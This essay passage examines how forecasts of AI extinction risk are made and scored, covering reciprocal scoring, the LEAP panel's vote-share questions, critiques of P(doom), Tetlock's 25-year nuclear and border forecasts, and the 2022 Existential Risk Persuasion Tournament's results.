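The XPT used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted the forecasts of superforecasters and experts. Those who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction. According to Hadshar, the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives a similar comparison for extinction from any cause, with 0.4% for the top fifth of superforecasters and 7% for the bottom fifth.

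The scores only weakly support the conclusion that the best-informed people are the least worried, although some evidence does connect skill at predicting others with accuracy on short-term questions. Superforecasters did better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so in a group whose median is low, someone with a low estimate could predict the median well without understanding anyone's arguments. The top fifth of AI experts was also only five people.

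### LEAP and its misread percentages

LEAP uses a related method for questions too vague to settle by measurement. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of its panellists would say at the end of 2030 that each description fitted best. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The panel's verdict will settle the question, so the institute can eventually score the forecasts. The institute also argued that a panel's collective judgment is more trustworthy than that of a single member, who might insist on "rapid" whatever happens.

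On average, experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid". When the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in November 2025, it described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), because a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

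The difference can be large. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%

LEAP scores these answers by squared error, so her best answer is 30%. If she had misread the question as asking for a plain probability, she would have said 20%. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it, and others probably did too. The institute has corrected its wording and now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately, but readers still can't tell from it which question each panellist was answering.

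LEAP avoids this confusion in its question about artificial general intelligence by asking for the chance that most panellists will agree it exists. The answer is a real probability, but it is the probability of the panel's verdict. Neither version would work for extinction because there would be no panel to ask.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not use these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), which they reissued in 2026, they say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction from AI has happened. The second is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they know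 how the frequency of impacts falls with asteroid size, but no comparable theory covers AI companies and governments.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". After months of debate in the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts still put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero. Narayanan and Kapoor think a good record on other questions does little to make such a forecast credible, just as few people would believe an excellent election forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year.

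They also argue that a track record cannot show whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. Each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. They calculate that each would have to answer about a hundred million questions under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

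Much of this difficulty comes from giving the two forecasters different questions, so that luck on everyday events hides the small difference between them. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation suggests that about 100,000 would be enough under either rule, and earthquake forecasters have that many. Only the 1,000 or so with a true probability below 1% would matter, because the two forecasters would agree on the rest. So a test could detect a general habit of exaggerating rare risks, but it could not show that someone who avoids the habit with earthquakes also avoids it with AI. The argument about aliens still applies there.

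*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) shows that proper scoring rules are a poor way to compare two imperfect forecasts of the extreme values of a quantity, such as the number of deaths in a disaster.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it and because a high P(doom) can signal loyalty to a community. They also argue that the log score's unlimited penalty should lead an uncertain forecaster to choose the high end of their range, but this is wrong if the forecaster wants the best average score. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% does best by reporting their honest estimate, which is the average, 5.05%.

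They doubt that reciprocal scoring can help, because it assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth. With so little evidence about extinction, more effort may not make forecasts more accurate. Now that the XPT has published its medians, forecasters in a future tournament could also copy them.

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that people who avoid numbers still make predictions, but vaguer ones. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a risk as negligible, which readers may take to mean anything from one in a hundred to one in a billion. She also argues that a forecast doesn't need a set of similar events. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34%. The forecast rose to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators still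 said there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows that probabilities can be useful for an unusual event, but forecasters could follow the news as the invasion approached, and they soon learned the outcome.

Another of Hickman's examples supports her case in a way she may not have intended. She imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-aided cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. After such an attack, the sceptic would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching a risk of one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000 today, ten times the sceptic's figure. Nobody could have found the mistake if the sceptic had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "worrying". But consistency is a modest achievement,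 since Ruth and Sam could both have consistent beliefs.

*P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), from the podcast Doom Debates, makes the more basic objection that the essay misunderstands Bayesian reasoning. On the Bayesian view, a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something, given what they know. A person can assign one to an event that has never happened, and should revise it as evidence comes in. Narayanan and Kapoor don't deny that people have such beliefs, but they argue that a government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it imposes burdens such as restrictions on the open release of AI models, and that a number from someone's intuition isn't such a reason.

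Harford doubts the numbers are useful for a different reason. He recalls a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not think about what kind of machine would supply it. The company could have forecast demand perfectly and still not foreseen laptops. Similarly, someone could know the correct P(doom) and still not know what to do about the danger.

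In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander replied that uncertainty "cuts both ways". He argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI would make it worse. He agrees with them that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Such policies exist for some decisions but not all. If a measure is justified when the risk is 3% but not when it is 0.4%, a government must either adopt it, acting on Sam's estimate, or reject it, acting on Ruth's. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to impose the measure, but that principle is about legitimate government and doesn't make Ruth's estimate more reliable than Sam's.

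## Political forecasts scored after up to 25 years

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, but we can now score some forecasts made decades ago. If people who forecast well at short range also did well 25 years ahead, that would be a reason to trust a good forecaster's estimate of existential risk from AI. The research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) treats the link between short-range and long-range calibration as an open question.

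### Why so few old forecasts can be scored

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked for collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague. For example, a 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so their calibration can't be checked. Often nobody had planned to check the forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful. There was also often no record of what a simple method would have predicted.

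Even precise forecasts can be scored in strange ways. In one study from 2013, about 38% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead came true roughly on time, but only 14% of longer ones did. In a follow-up on long-range forecasts, funded by Open Philanthropy, the same researchers treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A forecaster in 1978 predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, but the researchers counted the forecast as a failure because the figure had reached 55% in 1985.

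Other scoring methods are too generous. Kott and Perconti examined 81 forecasts for 2020, some of them from a novel, in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), and judged their accuracy "quite high". They left out vague statements, treated predictions that something could happen as predictions that it would, and counted a technology as available if anyone in the world had a fully tested system. All the forecasts were of technologies that would exist, so someone who believed every one would have scored well without being able to tell which technologies would arrive.

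The results also depend on whose forecasts are scored. *The track record of futurists seems fine* bases the conclusion in its title on the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Dan Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found their record poor.

### The 25-year study

The best exception comes from Philip Tetlock's early research on expert judgment, which included a few questions with deadlines up to 25 years away. The last deadline passed in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

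Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 possible nuclear powers, nearly all of them countries, would declare that it had nuclear weapons and prove it with a test explosion. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes, such as a breakaway from Canada or a new border between Russia and Ukraine. Everyone gave separate probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers counted 15 people as specialists on nuclear weapons and 9 as specialists on borders, based on participants' own accounts of their careers and publications. The rest were highly educated generalists.

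These forecasters had not practised in communities like today's, because the platforms described earlier did not exist yet. Muehlhauser also suspects that few, if any, of the experts in Tetlock's project had done calibration training. They answered anonymously and covered about one country a minute. The study can therefore test whether long-range forecasting skill exists, but not whether practice produces it.

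The table gives Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better. The base-rate rule gives every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the event happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so beating the rule is an achievement.

| Subject and horizon | Events | Base-rate rule | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 1 of 42 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
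| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 4 of 42 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 5 of 42 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 4 of 40 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 5 of 40 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 9 of 40 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The specialists' forecasts about nuclear weapons were clearly better than the generalists'. On the 25-year questions, the specialists gave an average of 72% to the countries that went on to test a weapon and 9% to the rest, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. Across all horizons, when the specialists gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists, so they were not just raising the alarm more often.

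The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because the five nuclear events involve only three countries. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, and Pakistan and North Korea count twice because both groups considered them. The significance tests treat 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate cases, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The result would still hold if some events had gone differently. For example, the specialists would have kept their lead if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, because they had given that outcome a slightly higher probability than the generalists had.

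### Why specialists did better only on nuclear weapons

A specialist can follow the technical steps of building a nuclear bomb. Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, suggests that generalists who relied on the news missed important details and overestimated how easy a bomb is to build. Borders change in many different ways, so someone who has studied secession in Nigeria may know little about the dispute between China and India. The political scientist Daniel Treisman argues that expertise helps most when events follow patterns that are regular enough to learn but not obvious to everyone.

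Another political scientist, Etel Solingen, thinks the generalists relied too much on a then-popular theory that countries facing dangerous neighbours would eventually want their own bomb. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues checked this against the forecasts for eight countries to which the theory applied but which did not become nuclear powers. The generalists gave six of them higher probabilities than the specialists did, including 14% against 6% for Saudi Arabia and 49% against 37% for Iraq. This fits Solingen's explanation, but most of the differences are small, and nobody recorded the generalists' reasoning.

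One forecaster's notes from 1997 show what specialist knowledge could add. The forecaster wrote that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away, and that Israel and the United States would make it hard for countries in the Middle East to build a bomb.

### How accuracy changed with the horizon

The Brier scores get worse at longer horizons, but this does not prove that skill declined, because more events happen in 25 years than in 5, which makes the questions harder. The base-rate rule's score gets worse too. The nuclear specialists did no better than that rule at 5 years, but at 25 years their score was about half the rule's (lower is better). On borders, forecasters beat the rule by about a third at 5 years but only about an eighth at 25.

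Results are similar on a measure of discrimination, the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case in which the event happened than to one in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Between 5 and 25 years, nuclear specialists' scores fell from 0.98 to 0.97, while generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75. The measure depends only on how forecasters ranked the cases, so greater confidence alone cannot explain the specialists' lead.

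However, the specialists' ranking at 5 years depended on one event, Pakistan's test. The study therefore gives little evidence on whether people who do well at 5 years also do well at 25.

Other data suggest that the decline over shorter periods can be gradual. Tetlock once wrote that his experts' accuracy fell towards chance by five years out. Muehlhauser examined the scores and found a smaller fall than he had expected. Forecasts one or two years ahead captured about 16% of the variation in outcomes, and those mostly three to five years ahead captured about 13%. In the Good Judgment Project, superforecasters were about as good at picking the right side of a yes/no question 375 days before it closed as 125 days before. Ordinary forecasters were no better than chance at 375 days.

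Tetlock and colleagues also checked whether each person's forecasts for different horizons fitted together. If an event has the same chance f of happening in every period, independently of the others, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A 20% chance over 5 years therefore implies 36% over 10 years and 67% over 25. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their forecasts too little for longer periods, and the nuclear specialists came closest to the formula. The same check works on beliefs about AI before the outcome is known. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1% a year until 2100 should put the total at about 52%. But the risk may change over time, so someone who gives a lower total may just expect it to fall.

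### A question with no past cases

The study supports some optimism, because it found that some people can foresee slow political changes decades ahead, at least when similar changes have happened before. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects in which between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years. Extinction caused by a new technology would not have qualified, because it has never happened. People forecasting nuclear proliferation could also study the countries that had already built bombs. AI has also changed quickly in recent years, unlike the subjects in the study.

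The study also could not have detected any skill at telling probabilities below 5% apart. People answered in steps of 10 percentage points, and the researchers told them to round down to zero if a probability was closer to zero than to 10%. About 65% of all the answers were zero. Ruth and Sam, who gave 0.4% and 3% for extinction, would both have answered zero.

One of the 1997 questions, about the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, comes closer to existential risk. No one had done so since 1945.

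| Horizon | Nuclear specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

There was no nuclear attack in the 25 years to 2022, so the specialists got better scores. But that outcome favours a forecast of 11% over one of 18% by a factor of only about 1.09, and an attack would have reversed the ranking. Even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would have been about a 28% chance of no attack in that period.

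Better scores would not help much with the longer-term forecasts either, because the two groups gave almost the same answers for 50 and 100 years. Answers did differ with people's general view of nuclear deterrence. Those who thought it fragile gave higher probabilities, and the correlation rose from 0.55 for the 10-year forecasts to 0.77 for the 100-year ones. If beliefs about AI work the same way, estimates for 2100 may depend more on someone's general view of AI than on anything that short-term questions can test.

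Biological attacks are another rare danger for which there is only a small record of forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes a project in which futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chance that various groups would carry out such attacks between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, and apparently only one took place. This is weak evidence that the forecasters were too pessimistic, because if the attacks were independent and the midpoints correct, there was about a 24% chance of one attack or none.

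These results give some support to both AI experts and superforecasters, so they don't settle which group to believe. The nuclear study favours people who know the subject, which would support the AI experts and their higher estimates of extinction risk. But the nuclear specialists were also less worried about nuclear war than the generalists, and the biosecurity experts seem to have worried too much, which would support the superforecasters. Knowing how AI systems work may also help less with predicting how governments and companies will respond to them, which may be more like forecasting border changes than forecasting which countries will build nuclear weapons.

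Poast has a broader objection to scoring predictions as simply right or wrong. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to major wars if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead, so the absence of a major war among the western powers does not show that he was wrong. Many warnings about AI are also conditional, because they describe what will happen unless governments or companies change course.

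Scored practice could even bias long-range forecasts. A question about whether something will happen by 2050 usually resolves early only if the event happens, so forecasters who want their points soon have a reason to lean towards "yes". *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) reports strong evidence that impatience affects forecasts on Metaculus and predicts that the distortion grows with the horizon, although most of the site's long-range questions have yet to resolve. Extinction questions lack this incentive because nobody would be left to receive points for a correct "yes".

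Tetlock and colleagues have suggested a new tournament starting in 2024. Some participants would receive a checklist for judging whether a country is likely to build a nuclear bomb, covering whether it has the means and whether its leaders think the benefits outweigh the sanctions. The experiment would test whether brief training can replace years of specialist knowledge in long-range forecasting, but the 25-year results would not arrive until 2049.

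## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people to forecast events two or three years away and to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. It wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether the most accurate short-range forecasters were more or less worried about extinction than the others. Enough short-range questions have now resolved to give a first answer on the second point.

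### Four rounds of forecasts

The tournament ran from June to October, and participants made their final forecasts the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hadshar divides the 169 participants into 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but also counts 88 superforecasters who answered the questions about AI, so the figures of 80 and 89 are probably swapped. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. Most of the others worked on pandemics, nuclear weapons or climate change.

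Everyone had to estimate the chance of human extinction and of a global catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, from AI and from other causes. Each person also answered a random selection from a list of 45 shorter-range questions, and could answer the rest too. They forecast in four rounds:

1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Everyone could then revise.
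3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, who argued and revised again.
4. The merged teams looked at one another's forecasts and made final changes.

Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, explains how it rewarded them. The organisers set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for the participants whose short-range forecasts proved most accurate. For forecasts about later dates, they used reciprocal scoring. Teammates also voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

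No money depended on what participants themselves believed about the long-run risks, and the tournament's best-known numbers are these unrewarded beliefs.

### The estimates before and after the debate

The table shows the final medians.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
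| Global catastrophe from AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Global catastrophe from AI | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' median probability of extinction from AI is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100, so some of the disagreement is about how soon the danger will arise. Dividing each group's 2100 median for extinction by its median for catastrophe suggests, very roughly, that superforecasters expected 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction and experts expected 25%. The groups disagreed far more about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity than about whether such a catastrophe would end in extinction.

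Both groups gave about a 0.004% chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where there is a geological record to start from. The experts therefore did not inflate every small probability.

Before any discussion, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.5% and the AI experts' was 6%. The gap therefore shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the ratio between the medians fell only from 12 to 8. The gap narrowed because the experts' median fell. The superforecasters' median also fell, which alone would have widened the gap, so the experts' arguments can hardly have caused that change. Karger suggests that the experts may have responded partly to news about growing attention to AI safety. He also warns that the statistical test for convergence treats the forecasts as independent, which they were not after months of discussion.

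Dropout makes the comparison harder to interpret. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* puts the dropout rate at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. The final median counts 88 superforecasters, so it apparently includes the last forecasts of people who left, some perhaps before they had engaged with the other group. That would make the debate look less persuasive than it was. Karger thinks the people who left would not have changed their forecasts much, but nobody can check this.

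A survey of the public raises a more basic doubt about the numbers. Several hundred people the Institute recruited online gave a median probability of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100, which was between the superforecasters' median and the experts'. The researchers then showed the same people a list of rare events with their known probabilities and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people picked the lowest probability still on it. They may have meant "extremely unlikely" and chosen a number that seemed to express it.

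At the time of the interview, the Institute had not tried this on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, because experts had usually thought about the risk before and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. This is plausible, but an effect a thousandth as large would still change an estimate 600-fold, and months of debate had failed to close a gap that was only eightfold.

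### Why so few people changed their minds

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill at prediction would produce good estimates. But few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

The groups were fairly close on how fast AI would improve, so that probably doesn't explain this difference. The median expert expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster by 2060. They disagreed more about the consequences. Experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% or 3%.

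After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070, meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as much. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The later question, unlike the first, covered extinction from any cause, so the real increases may be a little smaller. A typical superforecaster who became certain that such AI would arrive by 2070 would therefore still be less worried than a typical expert who was unsure. Judging by these answers, the rapid progress since 2022 should raise superforecasters' estimates, perhaps fourfold, but they would still be lower than the experts'.

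The remaining disagreement was about things with no track record. The less worried participants argued that killing everyone would be very hard, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. They also expected regulators to keep AI away from critical systems. The more worried participants replied that an AI could use engineered diseases or attack supply chains, would need to succeed only once, and would get control of important systems because that would be efficient. Neither a superforecaster's usual method nor an expert's knowledge of how language models work helps much with such questions.

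The quality of the discussion varied. Karger, who read along as an administrator, recalls experts who justified their numbers by citing Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, and superforecasters who answered that this was one philosopher's opinion. Those exchanges were unproductive, but in others, people revised their forecasts after someone pointed out a fact they had forgotten.

Several participants blame the format. In the comments on the Institute's announcement, one writes that participants had already been working for months when superforecasters and experts met, and that the forum was optional at that stage. Another spent about 90 minutes on a first forecast about pandemics, but feedback came so late that they had forgotten their reasoning. A third doubted that anyone could settle such complicated questions in a comment thread and had wanted to set up calls.

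The published paper may also say that people change their minds more easily in private, and that the tournament might have done better to keep forecasts anonymous after the first round. *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of the paper's versions, quotes a passage that says this.

Better conditions would probably have helped somewhat, but lack of time is unlikely to be the main reason the tournament's participants barely converged. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later study in which sceptics and worried participants could concentrate on AI, and they barely converged either.

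*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for why participants failed to persuade each other. They may have been looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, rather than weighing clues like ideal Bayesians. They may also have felt freer to do this when the deadline was further away, because nobody could embarrass them with the answer. In support, the paper reports that people very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

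The pattern is real, but an honest and careful person could also produce it. Someone who expects AI to surpass humans decades from now, and to become dangerous only then, should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating how many people share one's view is better evidence of bias, though it shows a mistake about other people and not necessarily about AI.

People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Karger suggests that these people may have good reasons to think the world is fragile, for instance because advances in AI could make the other dangers worse, or they may just be pessimists. The tournament's results aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

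Recruitment probably widened the gap between the groups. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement were already worried about AI. But who declined to take part may have narrowed the gap. Three superforecasters told Karger they were declining because they thought the risks were not real, and the most alarmed experts may have been too busy working on the problem to spend four months forecasting it.

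Despite these differences, the groups had similar priorities. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, both gave AI the largest share. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38% can still think AI is the most neglected risk.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would be at about the 3rd percentile of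 the tournament.

AI was an exception to the equality. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
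| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The outcomes surprised both groups, but the superforecasters much more. As with Ruth and Sam, the ratios of these probabilities measure how far the results should shift someone's trust. Multiplying the four ratios favours the experts by about 65 to 1, but that treats the outcomes as independent, when all four came from the same rapid improvement in language models. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1. The right figure is probably somewhere in between. Even 3 to 1 is stronger evidence than survival to 2100 could ever provide for the superforecasters' estimate over the experts'.

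Experts' forecasts were further off than superforecasters' on the questions about climate technology, which is a reason to be cautious about concluding that experts understand their subjects better. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had predicted 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

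In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did. That made them less wrong about AI, where progress sped up, and more wrong about green technology, where it didn't. People may go into a field because they expect great things of it, or come to expect them after years among like-minded colleagues. So some of the AI experts' advantage may reflect a general tendency to expect dramatic change, which happened to be right for AI. This is only a suspicion, since it rests on two fields and a handful of questions, but it matters because the same tendency would raise their estimates of the probability of extinction.

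The individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. This partly reflects the choice of questions. Many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and the rules are hard to beat on those. Their success on such questions does not show that they would forecast extinction risk well, because the no-change rule would give extinction a probability of zero every year, including the year it occurred.

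The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, roughly the difference between the 50th and 84th percentiles. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend. Most participants underestimated AI progress, so the median did too. The median also doesn't provide a single estimate of extinction risk, because it depends on how many experts and how many superforecasters are included.

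### Were the accurate forecasters more worried or less?

The Institute next divided participants into four equal groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and found no pattern in the groups' estimates of the risks in 2100. The correlations between short-range accuracy and beliefs about the long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

In this tournament, superforecasters were not more accurate than the experts, and among all participants, the more accurate were no less worried. This weakens the popular argument that people should believe superforecasters' lower estimates of extinction risk because they are better forecasters. The result also casts some doubt on the finding that people who were good at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. If that skill were a sign of general accuracy, the more accurate participants would probably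 have given lower estimates too.

How much more the result can bear depends on whether the tournament could have detected a link if one existed. Luck is one obstacle. If 169 people are scored without any luck, a correlation bigger than about 0.15 will usually stand out from zero. But 38 questions, of which many people answered only some, measure skill imprecisely. The correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

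true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill)

If that share were a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, and the Institute would have had about an even chance of detecting it. It would probably still have detected a very strong correlation.

The easy questions add less information than their number suggests. Suppose one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 3%, and it does not happen. Their Brier scores, on the 0-to-1 scale, differ by 0.0008. If they had instead given 10% and 25% to something that did happen, such as a high score on MATH, their scores would differ by about 0.25, some 300 times as much. The small advantage on easy questions also always goes to whoever gave the lower number, so people who habitually give low probabilities do better on them, whether or not that habit comes from insight.

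Opposite correlations on different subjects may have cancelled out. People who expect dramatic change would have done relatively well on the AI questions and badly on the questions about green technology and about disasters that did not occur. If these people also tend to worry about extinction, greater worry could be linked to more accuracy on AI and less accuracy on other subjects, with no link visible in an average over all 38 questions. Calculating the correlation separately for each subject would test this, but the result for AI would be very noisy because it would depend on only four outcomes, which moved together.

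The narrow range of skill in the tournament may also have weakened any correlation between accuracy and beliefs about AI risk. Nearly everyone in it was a proven forecaster or had passed a screening for expertise. A correlation of 0.4 in a broad population falls to about 0.21 in a group where skill varies half as much. The gap of 0.18 standard deviations makes the range look narrower than it was, because it compares group averages, and individuals within each group must have differed by more. Including the public could in principle widen the range, since its members were far less accurate on the resolved questions. The public survey's first answer for extinction from AI, 2%, fell between the answers of the two skilled groups, which fits the absence of a link. However, the 2% is very weak evidence, because the public's later answer was one in 30 million.

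A deeper problem is that worried and unworried participants made similar short-range forecasts. Before the results were known, Karger and the other researchers compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found hardly any short-range questions on which the two groups had very different medians. Scoring cannot separate people who give the same answers, even if they answer many more questions of the same kind. Karger therefore predicted in 2024 that the scores would give an unclear picture. He compared the participants' position to standing near the start of a curve that might stay flat or shoot upwards, when both possibilities still look alike.

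A correlation near zero means that we cannot tell from these three years of results on these questions whose beliefs about extinction were better. Forecasting skill may still be useful for thinking about extinction.

The two groups were equally accurate on short-range questions, but their medians for extinction from AI by 2100 differ by a factor of about eight. At least one median must be wrong by a factor of at least √8, or about 2.8, and if the true probability lies outside the range between them, one is wrong by a factor of more than eight. Whatever skill both groups had at short-range forecasting was therefore not enough to prevent a large error about extinction in at least one of them.

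### What the 2030 questions can add

The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his writing on the dangers of advanced AI, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by a factor of 9, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09. The answer also depends on one man's judgment, but artificial general intelligence is much closer to the source of the danger than a benchmark is.

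Others concern AI's effect on the economy, including the share of adults in rich countries who are working or looking for work and the share of American output that comes from software and information services. These may be more informative than more benchmarks, because the groups disagreed strongly about economic growth. The superforecasters' expectation of slow, well-managed change will look worse if AI has transformed work by 2030, and the experts' view will look worse if very capable AI has had little effect.

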